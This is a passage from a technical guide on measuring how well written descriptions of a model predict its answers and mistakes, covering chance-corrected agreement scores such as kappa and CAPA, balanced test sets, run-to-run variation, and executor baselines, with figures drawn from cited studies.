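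Evaluators can obtain a confidence interval for kappa by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, and recompute kappa. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95 per cent of the values as the interval. The method also works for the error match rate and the other measures. To compare two descriptions, evaluators should draw the same items for both each time and look at the difference between their scores, because the difference often varies less than either score does.

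### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to fix two faults of error consistency. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. It also uses only each model's top answer, although a language model assigns a probability to every option. They designed CAPA to study whether language models that grade other models favour those that resemble them, but it applies to any two sets of answers.

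CAPA keeps kappa's formula but changes how both observed agreement and chance agreement are calculated. The observed agreement on an item is the probability that the two sides would give the same answer if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. If the two sides give an option probabilities p₁ and p₂, the observed agreement is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over all options. CAPA averages this sum over the test items.

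The expected agreement again assumes independence. Both sides are right by chance with probability as. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − s), but now that counts as agreement only if they pick the same wrong option, which happens with probability 1/(K − 1) if wrong answers are spread evenly:

expected agreement = as + (1 − a)(1 − s) / (K − 1)

Here a and s are the average probabilities that each side gives to the correct option. If each side gives probability 1 to a single answer, a and s are ordinary accuracies, and the observed agreement is fidelity, the share of items on which both sides give the same answer. In that case, CAPA is fidelity corrected for chance.

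Suppose each subtraction becomes a question with four options. For 50 − 17 they might be 33, 47, 40 and 23, so that the correct answer and the answers under B and C are all available, and suppose the model still chooses the answers it gave before. The expected agreement is the same for B and C, because they have the same gold accuracy:

0.90 × 0.93 + (0.10 × 0.07) / 3 = 0.8393

The observed agreement differs:

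- CAPA for B = (0.95 − 0.8393) / (1 − 0.8393) = 0.1107 / 0.1607 = 0.69
- CAPA for C = (0.89 − 0.8393) / (1 − 0.8393) = 0.0507 / 0.1607 = 0.32

CAPA ranks the correct faulty rule well above the incorrect one. When answers are open-ended, as in ordinary subtraction, Goel and colleagues recommend leaving out the second term of the expected agreement, since two independent systems would almost never give the same wrong answer when the possibilities are unlimited. The values hardly change, at 0.69 for B and 0.33 for C. On a task with two options, K − 1 is 1, so CAPA with single answers is identical to error consistency.

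As before, A scores 0 because its observed and expected agreement are both 0.90. This puts A below C, although A has the higher fidelity. C scores higher on CAPA because it goes wrong mostly where the model does, and this overlap is greater than chance would produce. But A is slightly better for predicting the model's next answer.

The table brings the results together:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
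| Fidelity | 90% | 95% | 89% |
| Error match rate | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| False error rate | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | undefined | 100% | 0% |
| Same wrong answer, out of items where either is wrong | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CAPA, four options | 0 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

The error match rate and the false error rate are the most useful pair for comparing descriptions of one model on one test set. They are easy to interpret, they separate missed mistakes from invented ones, and together with the model's accuracy they determine fidelity. Error consistency is also useful when a description has a low error match rate. A high value then suggests that the describer found where the model fails but misdescribed how, and that a small correction to the description might fix the wrong predictions. CAPA is more useful for comparing results across tasks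 with different numbers of options, because a raw match rate of 40 per cent can be ordinary on one task and unusually high on another.

Using probabilities instead of single answers can change CAPA considerably. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models, one that assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two options and another that assigns 0.51 and 0.49. The models are nearly identical, but their top answers differ, so they disagree completely if only single answers are compared. By CAPA's formula, their agreement on that item is 0.50. If one model assigns 0.99 and 0.01 and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49, their top answers are the same and their agreement is 0.51.

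The benefit of comparing probabilities is less clear for descriptions. A person or program following a description usually returns one answer. A language model returns probabilities, but these partly reflect its own uncertainty about how to carry out the instruction, which is not a feature of the description. Even if two systems' probabilities match on every option, their CAPA is below 1 unless they are certain of every answer, because two draws from the same uncertain distribution can differ. Single answers are therefore safer to use unless the description itself states probabilities.

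### Mistakes that most models make

CAPA's chance level assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues make this assumption because an option letter such as "B" stands for a different answer in each multiple-choice question, which leaves no basis for a better estimate. But some wrong options are usually more plausible than others. For 50 − 17, a student or a model is more likely to answer 47 than 12. Some questions are also harder than others for everyone. Agreement above the chance level may therefore be due to the questions as much as to the model.

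In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how far this kind of clustering goes. They gave 32 language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it is to choose the likelier of two explanations for a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer was the gold label.

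All 32 models disagreed with the gold label on 38, 8 and 4 items in the three datasets respectively. If their errors had been independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item in each dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors are not independent, but they do not infer that the models share a flaw, because differences in item difficulty could produce the same clustering.

Models can get the same items wrong simply because those items are hard, even if the models share no training data or habits of reasoning. Suppose every model gets each of the 40 hardest items out of 1,000 wrong with probability 0.99, and their errors are otherwise independent. All 32 models would then be wrong on about 40 × 0.99³², or 29, of these items.

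The gold label can be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. None of the models gave the official answer on 160 of them. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. For most of the 160 questions, however, the official answer was the only correct one.

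Faulty gold labels distort all the measures that depend on knowing which answers are mistakes, but they do not affect fidelity. If the answer key gives 43 for 50 − 17 and the model answers 33, the model's correct answer counts as a mistake. Description A also gives 33, so it appears to reproduce that mistake, and its error match rate rises above zero although it describes none of the model's faults. Items on which many models give the same supposedly wrong answer are worth checking by hand before scoring.

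The error match rate counts a mistake that most models make the same as one peculiar to the described model. This is appropriate when the goal is to predict that model's answers. But researchers often want a description to express something the model has learned, and matching common mistakes is weak evidence that it does, because the description may express only which wrong answers the task makes likely. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) makes the converse point that, in studies of difficulty, a single model's errors reflect both the difficulty of the items and that model's own weaknesses and biases. Researchers cannot separate the two using one model's answers alone.

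### Comparison with other models' outputs

Other models' answers can serve as a control. The version below is a proposal, not an established procedure, and its figures are invented. It extends an idea from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which uses how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincide on a question to estimate how often two models' wrong answers should.

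The evaluator gives the same test items, with the same prompt, to several comparison models. The evaluator then takes the executor's answers under the description, without changing them, and scores them against each model's answers. If the description captures something particular to the described model, it should fit that model better than the others.

Fidelity is a poor choice of score because the comparison models differ in accuracy. B is usually right, so it agrees with a comparison model that is always right on 93 per cent of items, almost as often as it agrees with the described model. A cleaner test uses only the items on which the description predicts a wrong answer, and the score is the share of them on which a model gives that wrong answer. For B, these are the 70 zero items. Every model is then scored on the same items and predictions, and its mistakes on other items don't affect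 the score.

| Model | Accuracy | Gives B's wrong answer on the 70 zero items | Fidelity of B to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described model | 90% | 60 (86%) | 95.0% |
| Comparison model 1 | 90% | 5 (7%) | 84.0% |
| Comparison model 2 | 90% | 58 (83%) | 94.6% |
| Comparison model 3 | 100% | 0 (0%) | 93.0% |

If all the comparison models resembled models 1 and 3, B would describe a fault peculiar to the described model. If they all resembled model 2, B would still describe the model correctly, but the fault would be common among models, and the difference between 60 and 58 items would be far too small to show otherwise. A description may also fit several other models clearly better than the one it is supposed to describe. In that case, the describer has probably written down a familiar type of error that the described model makes only occasionally.

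If a description fits the described model best, that means little when there are few comparison models. With three comparison models, a description with no special connection to the described model would still fit it best one time in four, if the models were otherwise interchangeable. Lowering that to one in twenty would take 19 comparison models.

The choice of comparison models also matters. A model closely related to the described one may share its fault. In an extreme case from the study by Kim and colleagues, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A description that fits a related model equally well may still be specific to that family of models. A sensible comparison set therefore includes both related models and models from other developers. All of them should be about as accurate as the described model, because any description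 of a fault will look distinctive when the other models never fail on the task.

The evaluator can use the same answers to split the error match rate in two. A mistake by the described model is shared if at least half of the comparison models give the same wrong answer, and idiosyncratic otherwise. Suppose 30 of the model's 100 mistakes are shared. A description that reproduces only those 30 has an error match rate of 30 per cent overall, with 100 per cent on the shared mistakes and 0 per cent on the idiosyncratic ones. A description that reproduces 30 of the 70 idiosyncratic mistakes and none of the shared ones also has an overall rate of 30 per cent, but only this second description would help someone tell the model apart from the comparison models.

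## Choosing test items and allowing for answers that vary

When the described model is mostly right, its answers differ from the correct answers on only a few items in a random test set. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, the evaluator needs its answers to about 5,000 items to collect 100 mistakes.

Carrying out the description on all 5,000 items would be wasteful, particularly if the executor is a person. Instead, the model can first answer all the items, and its answers can be compared with the gold labels. The executor then needs only the items the model got wrong and a sample of those it got right.

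### Balancing by model correctness

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took this step in an experiment on whether explanations help people predict a model. One neural network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right on 81 and 83 per cent of test items, so a participant could have predicted their answers with about that accuracy by ignoring the explanations and giving the true label.

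To remove this shortcut, Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A participant who always gives the true label then scores 50 per cent, as does one who gives the same label for every item.

The study compared five explanation methods and had 32 participants, all undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated the predictions, so any improvement came from the explanations. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input, its true label and the network's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the edits changed the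 network's output, so always answering "no change" would score 50 per cent.

Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted the network's output correctly 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on the income data. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an output, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, with a 95 per cent margin of 8.8. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. No other result was statistically significant. The study reports 20 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. These results concern small networks and explanations of single outputs, but the balancing step works for any described model with gold labels.

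In the subtraction example, a balanced set contains all 100 mistakes and 100 of the 900 items that the model gets right. Description A matches all 100 correct items and none of the mistakes, so it scores 50 per cent. Description B matches 60 of the mistakes and, on average, 98.9 of the correct items, so it scores 79 per cent. The last column of the table covers only the 70 zero items, where A and B give different answers.

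| Description | Random items | Balanced items | Items where A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: subtract | 90% | 50% | 14% |
| B: copy the lower digit at zeros | 95% | 79% | 86% |
| C: write 0 at zeros | 89% | 49% | 0% |

### Returning to the natural mix

A balanced score does not estimate how often a description will predict the model's answers in ordinary use. In the earlier variation, where the fault appeared on only 30 of the 70 zero items, B would score 69 per cent on a balanced set and A would score 50 per cent. But on the natural mix, A predicts the model's answers slightly more often, 93 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for B.

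To recover ordinary fidelity, the evaluator weights the score on each half by the share of that kind of item in the full pool, as in the earlier formula. For B in the original example, 0.9 × 890/900 + 0.1 × 0.60 gives 95 per cent again. The weights come from the model's accuracy on the full pool, so the evaluator has to record that accuracy before discarding items.

Reweighting also magnifies sampling error in the correct half. B gives a wrong answer on only 10 of the 900 items that the model gets right, and a random sample of 100 of those items would include none of the ten about 31 per cent of the time. B would then appear to make no false errors, and its estimated fidelity would be 96 per cent. An evaluator who cares mainly about fidelity in use should therefore include more correct items than mistakes.

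### How many mistakes are enough

The standard error of an error match rate p measured on n mistakes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 60 per cent, that is about 5 percentage points with 100 mistakes and about 15 with 10. Halving the standard error takes four times as many mistakes.

Comparing two descriptions can take a smaller sample of mistakes if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose one description matches 60 per cent of the mistakes and the other matches 50 per cent. With a separate sample for each, a difference of that size would need about 190 mistakes per sample to reach significance. With a shared sample, about 60 mistakes are enough if the better description matches every mistake the other does. The two would then differ on six mistakes, all in favour of the same description, which would happen by luck only about 3 per cent of the time.

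### Items on which descriptions disagree

Another way to choose items is to follow each competing description on a large pool of inputs and keep the inputs where the answers differ. Researchers don't need gold labels or the described model's answers until they have selected the items. The method comes from vision research. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes comparing neural networks as models of human recognition by showing people images that the networks classify differently. Researchers can search for such images in large collections or generate them.

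This widens the gap between A and B from 5 points to 72, as the table's last column shows. The scores are useful only for comparing the descriptions used to produce the set. A scores 14 per cent here, but its fidelity on ordinary subtractions is 90 per cent, so the low score does not mean that A is a poor guide to the model. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), which applied the method to judgments of how different two faces look, also treats accuracy on such a set as a way to compare models, not as an absolute benchmark. The set also cannot reveal a fault that all the competing descriptions miss, because they give the same answers where it occurs.

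Generated inputs can also be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal's editing procedure turned one review into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." They acknowledged that no real review would read like this, but kept such inputs because a model will still respond to them and they wanted to assess all its possible behaviour. That is reasonable for studying how a model works. But when the aim is to predict a model in use, a description could score lower than a rival solely because of inputs that no user would type. Evaluators can avoid this problem by selecting, from a pool of real inputs, those for which the descriptions predict different answers. If the pool contains none, the choice between the descriptions makes no difference to predictions on inputs of that kind.

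### Answers that change between runs

The scores so far treat M(x) as one fixed answer. Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent. Two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A description that always predicts "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time, the most any fixed prediction can achieve.

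The first figure is the model's *self-agreement* on the item and the second is the *noise ceiling*, the highest fidelity that a fixed prediction can achieve. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

self-agreement = p₁² + p₂² + …

noise ceiling = the largest of p₁, p₂, …

For a test set, the evaluator averages the self-agreement and the ceiling over the items. The average ceiling always lies between the average self-agreement and its square root. If two runs agree on 90 per cent of items, the best possible fixed description has a fidelity between 90 and 95 per cent, so a description that scores 89 per cent has little room to improve.

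More runs narrow the range, but using the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the estimate of the ceiling makes it too high, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. For an item with a true 50/50 split, the estimate averages 75 per cent with two runs and 62 per cent with ten. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, derived a bound on this bias for questions with two answers. To minimise the worst-case error for a fixed number of calls to the model, Nowak recommends making the number of items and the number of runs per item each roughly proportional to the square root of the number of calls. With 1,000 calls, the exact formula gives about 20 items with 50 runs each. That is too few items for finding mistakes, and models that rarely change their answers need far fewer runs.

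A simple check is to find the most common answer in half of the runs and count how often it appears in the other half. This estimate is too low on average, because the most common answer in the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely answer. The true ceiling should therefore lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

Extra runs cannot replace extra items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into *prediction noise*, from different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, from the choice of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise. This can still help considerably when comparing two models on the same questions, because Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in that case. On the 164 programming problems by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, averaging lowers the smallest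 difference in accuracy that is typically significant from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. But a hundred runs on each of ten mistakes still provide evidence about only ten items.

### Separating repeatable mistakes from noise

In the subtraction example, the model copied the lower digit on 60 of the 70 zero items. It might always copy on those 60 and never on the other 10, or it might copy on any zero item with probability 6/7. A second run can distinguish these cases, because all 70 answers stay the same in the first case but only about 76 per cent do in the second.

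In the first case, B lacks a condition that would explain the ten exceptions, and a better description might include it. In the second case, B already makes the best fixed prediction on every zero item, and the ten mismatches are noise.

The 40 scattered mistakes may also be random slips that fall on different items in each run. The evaluator can count a mistake as repeatable only if the same wrong answer appears in most runs. If the copying and the slips are both random, then with enough runs all 70 zero items count as repeatable mistakes and none of the others do. B then reproduces every repeatable mistake, although its error match rate on the first run was only 60 per cent. It is best to separate repeatable mistakes from slips before balancing the test set, because items that went wrong in a single run will include many slips.

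How often a language model repeats the same mistake depends heavily on the task. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight answers per problem from two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch on or off, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. On two multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, the probability was 0.74 to 0.77 with reasoning and 0.59 to 0.65 without. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers up to 999, it was 0.19 to 0.26 with reasoning and 0.10 to 0.14 without. Reasoning raised the probability in all ten comparisons, although many of the individual differences are uncertain.

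These figures limit how well a description can predict specific wrong answers. With reasoning on, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same AIME problem are the same with probability 0.26. By the square-root rule, a fixed prediction for each problem would match at most about 51 per cent of the model's wrong answers.

As models get larger, a higher proportion of their mistakes seems to be repeatable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent if all 15 randomly sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

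Even so, many of a strong model's mistakes in a single run can be noise. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when frontier models missed a question on this law-school admission test, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. But on the paper's larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5's first answers were 97.3 per cent correct, with about 28 mistakes, and taking the most common of five answers corrected 18 of them. A description scored against the first answers alone would have lost credit for failing to predict mistakes that the model does not usually make.

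### Mistakes that depend on wording

Repeating the same prompt can make a mistake look more stable than it is. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from students who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. A model was "confidently wrong" on a question if at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed and at most 30 per cent were correct. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student on 28 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and for at least one student on 50 per cent. Typically only two or three students ran each question, so the 28 per cent figure might be much lower with a wider range of prompts.

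In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to test whether each question has one stable set of answer probabilities. For each group of samples whose most common answer was wrong, they predicted the agreement within the group from the answers in the question's other groups. The predictions accounted for 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59 to 78 per cent on AIME. Letting the probabilities differ between groups was more than enough to explain the rest. For five open models tested under one fixed protocol, however, stable probabilities explained nearly all the agreement. The comparison cannot show whether this difference comes from the models or from how the researchers collected the answers.

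A model's answers can vary with the wording of a question even when randomness is removed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models with settings that always select the most probable next word, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. They reworded the questions without changing their meaning. In the worst cases, the model was right on the original wording but wrong on most rewordings, or the reverse, for about 23 per cent of questions, and 47 per cent of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points.

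The order of options can also matter. When Ding tested GPT-4.1 on 48 questions, the model's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56 per cent of them. A repeated wrong "C" may therefore reflect the option's position rather than its content. To find out whether a description captures a mistake about the subject, an evaluator should vary the wording and shuffle the options as well as repeat the prompt.

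### Predicting probabilities

Sometimes the variation is part of the behaviour worth describing. A model that complies with a harmful request 30 per cent of the time differs importantly from one that never does, but the best fixed prediction for both is a refusal. Ordinary fidelity even penalises a description that states the probabilities accurately. For the model that answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time, an executor that answers "yes" at random at the same rate matches it on only 58 per cent of runs, while one that always answers "yes" matches it on 70 per cent.

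The solution is to have the executor state a probability and to score that. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, did this for yes-or-no questions about topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Their main score was the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the model answers "yes" with probability y and the prediction is q, this is

y ln(y/q) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero only when q equals y. For y = 0.7, it is 0.08 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.78 for a prediction of 0.99, so it penalizes false certainty much more than vagueness. An evaluator who can see only sampled answers can average −ln(the predicted probability of each sampled answer) instead, which ranks descriptions the same way with enough samples.

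*ALMANACS* also avoids the shortcut that Hase and Bansal removed by balancing. Its questions have no objectively correct answer, so nobody can predict the model's answers by knowing the correct ones. The drawback is that measures such as the error match rate do not apply.

Mills and colleagues tested four explanation methods on two small language models. GPT-4 was the executor, and for each new question it was given ten similar questions and the described model's probabilities for them, with or without explanations. Without explanations, the average divergence was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.10, so no method gave a reliable improvement.

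A separate test showed that GPT-4 could use a good explanation. The researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula and told GPT-4 in words which parts of a question mattered most and in which direction they shifted the answer. This reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving GPT-4 the formula's weights reduced it to 0.16. These two explanations stated a general rule, as a task description does, whereas the four methods had explained individual answers.

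## When the executor ignores the description or shares the model's mistakes

The scores for descriptions A, B and C assumed an executor that applies each description exactly as written. People and language models often don't. They already know how to subtract, so they may ignore the description, and they also make mistakes of their own. The score therefore depends on the executor as well as the description.

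### How the executor changes the score

The described model makes 100 mistakes in the 1,000 subtractions, 60 of them from copying the lower digit at zeros. The table shows how A and B would score with four hypothetical executors. The one that ignores the fault subtracts correctly whichever description it gets. The confused one tries to apply B but writes some other wrong answer on all 70 items with zeros. The last one has the same fault as the described model, and under A it copies the digit on 45 of the 60 items without being told to.

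| Executor | Fidelity of A | Fidelity of B | Error match rate of A | Error match rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies descriptions exactly | 90% | 95% | 0% | 60% |
| Ignores the stated fault | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Cannot carry out the stated fault | 90% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Shares the fault on 45 items | 94.5% | 95% | 45% | 60% |

An evaluator using the executor that ignores the fault would conclude that B is no better than A. With the confused executor, B looks slightly worse than A. With the executor that shares the fault, A gets credit for 45 mistakes it doesn't mention, and B's lead shrinks from five points to half a point.

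A description can also score well by listing the model's answers to test items. Suppose the describer had seen the test items and wrote "Subtract the second number from the first, except that 50 − 17 is 47, 80 − 26 is 66", and so on for all 60 mistakes. An exact executor would then reach 96 per cent fidelity, one point more than with B, because the list leaves out the ten zero items that the model gets right. But the list wouldn't help the executor predict the model's answer to a zero item outside the test set.

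A simple check on the executor is to give it several descriptions that imply different answers to the same item. For 50 − 17, A implies 33, B implies 47 and C implies 40. An executor that returns those three answers is following the descriptions. If it returns 33 every time, it is solving the task and ignoring the descriptions. If it returns 47 every time, it is making that mistake itself, whichever description it is given. Any other answer suggests that it cannot carry out the rule. The check needs no new answers from the described model, and it works even though C is false. Mills and colleagues made a similar check when they tested whether GPT-4 could use a description of a formula they had written themselves.

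### The no-description baseline

The *no-description baseline* is the executor's fidelity when it sees the inputs and the general task but not the description under test. The *gain* is the executor's fidelity with the description minus this baseline. When the executor shares the model's fault and the general task is "subtract", the baseline is 94.5 per cent, so B's gain is only half a percentage point.

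The two prompts should differ only in the description. This is easy to get wrong when the executor also sees examples of the model's answers, because those examples are also evidence about the model. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used two baselines to handle this. It studied *concept-based explanations*, which express what a text classifier has learned as a set of concepts. Each concept is shown as a few words, with a rating of how strongly it counts for or against a class.

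Their test has three phases. The executor first receives the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter for each class. It may then see example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations, because these could reveal the predictions. For explanation prompts that include examples, the baseline prompt contains the task and the examples. For the others, it contains only the task.

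The executor in most of these tests was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It worked through 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7.

### High scores without an explanation

In 2026, Poché and colleagues replicated *ConSim* with different classifiers and executors, and asked how much the explanations contributed. They added two kinds of explanation: *attributions*, which rate how much each word influenced a prediction, and *rationales*, which are written justifications. The six datasets included film reviews, news articles, short biographies labelled by occupation, and comments labelled by emotion. The executors were four open models with at most 15 billion parameters: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

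Each sample contained 40 texts, 20 as possible examples and 20 for testing. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40, so an executor that always gives the gold label has an expected score of 0.5. The researchers drew 50 samples for each dataset, or for each group of three classes in the two datasets with 28 classes.

The executors scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the class names, with no explanation and none of the classifier's predictions. The classifier gets half of the texts right, so matching it on all of those contributes only 0.5 to an executor's score. The other 0.2 must come from the half it gets wrong, so the executor must match at least 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent, of the classifier's mistakes.

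An executor cannot get such a score by solving the task correctly. The executors gave the same wrong answers as the classifier, or at least the same answers that the dataset counts as wrong. Some texts probably mislead any reader, and some gold labels may be faulty. The choice of classes may also have contributed. For the biographies and one emotion dataset, the researchers picked groups that the classifier often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. Another model may well confuse them too.

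The IMDB film reviews gave the opposite result, because the executors labelled the reviews themselves instead of following the description. Their predictions nearly always matched the gold labels, and with prompts that contained no examples, every executor matched them more than 90 per cent of the time. The predictions matched the classifier's own answers only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, about what a perfect judge of sentiment would get on a balanced set.

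Explanations made little difference. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three points over the matching baseline. Attributions reliably improved the score only for Qwen, and rationales did not reliably improve it for any of the three. Across all the executors, any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time.

The quality of the concepts also affected scores less than one would expect. For the class "dentist", one extraction method showed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for the class, while another showed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the group of three medical occupations.

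The executors might have misunderstood the task, since the standard prompt was to assign a class to each text. The researchers therefore tried a prompt with instructions for Qwen to reproduce another classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". Scores generally fell, probably because an executor given this instruction doesn't know which of its answers to change, and may change some that would have matched.

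Of the executors in the table, Llama-3.1-8B came closest to the confused executor. Its average score was lower with every kind of explanation than with none, and four of the five differences were statistically significant. It also agreed with the classifiers less than the other executors did, which suggests it was worse at the task in general.

In Poché and colleagues' interpretation, which they call the *shortcut hypothesis*, the executor's predictions depend mainly on its prior knowledge of the task, and explanations change them only slightly. In support, they point out that the gains were clearest on the comments labelled by emotion, where classes such as anger and annoyance are hard to tell apart and the executors did worse without explanations. They add that the results do not show that the executors failed to use the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little useful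 information.

The experiment supports including a baseline more strongly than it supports expecting every executor to ignore a description like B. The executors were small and did not reason before answering, and their training data probably included similar tasks. A list of weighted concepts is also harder to apply than a rule that states which wrong answer to write.

### Hiding the class names

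One way to stop executors from solving the task themselves is to replace class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", as *ConSim* did in one variant. An executor that sees only the new labels can only guess, so any accuracy above chance must come from the examples and explanations.

The replication exposed a flaw in this remedy. Poché and colleagues added a control explanation whose only concepts were the class names, so it contained no information about how the classifier decides. When the class names were visible, its average score differed from the no-explanation baseline by only 0.002. When they were hidden, it scored 0.022 above the best real method and 0.138 above the baseline. The explanation linked "Class_0" with "surgeon", so the executor could classify the text from its own knowledge and choose the matching label.

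When labels are hidden, a task description can therefore raise its score by stating the intended task. On a balanced set, "Class_0 is for positive reviews and Class_1 for negative ones" would raise the score a great deal without predicting any of the model's mistakes. Forbidding the original label names would not prevent this, because a synonym or a hint can also reveal what the labels mean.

The researchers recommend that evaluators oversample the described model's mistakes and, when they hide labels, include a control that reveals them. Evaluators should test several executors, preferably capable ones, and report each executor's results separately. They should use enough samples for stable estimates and report effect sizes along with statistical significance. Where possible, they should choose new or difficult tasks that an executor cannot easily solve from its training.

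### Mistakes that models share

A more capable executor should be better at carrying out descriptions, but it may also share more of its remaining mistakes with the described model. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used no descriptions, so their figures show what an evaluator might expect from executors working without one.

On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which covered 349 models and mostly used questions with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

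Agreement was higher when both models were more accurate. In the regression Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data, two models from different companies with average accuracy give the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions that both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74 per cent.

Choosing an executor from another company helps only a little. Sharing a developer added about 2 points to agreement on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated connection, so an evaluator would not have guessed this from their names. This is a good reason to measure the baseline for each executor.

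These percentages cover only items that both models get wrong, and an accurate executor gets fewer items wrong. Suppose the described model makes 100 mistakes. An average executor that is also wrong on 30 of those items, and gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, reproduces 18 of the mistakes without using the description. A better executor that is wrong on 15 and matches 74 per cent of the time reproduces about 11. The recommendation to prefer capable executors can therefore still be sound, but it depends on how often the wrong answers match as well as on the executor's accuracy.

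Shared mistakes cause a different problem when the gold labels come from a language model. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for others. Each model used as a key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. An evaluator who used such a key would miss these mistakes, so a description would get no credit for predicting them and would appear wrong where it gave the correct answer.

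### Adjusting for explanations that reveal the answer

An explanation of a single answer often contains that answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model answers "exhaustion" and explains that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. An executor given this explanation could pick "exhaustion" without reading the question.

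Hase and colleagues check for this by asking the executor to predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation *leaks* the answer. Explanations written by people leaked about 85 per cent of the time on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent of the time on a set of sentence pairs, where the task is to say how one sentence relates to the other. They don't consider a leaking explanation bad, but want to know whether it contributes anything else.

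Their score first takes the gain on each item:

gain = (1 if the executor is right with the input and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right with the input alone, otherwise 0)

It then averages the gain separately for the two groups and gives each group equal weight:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

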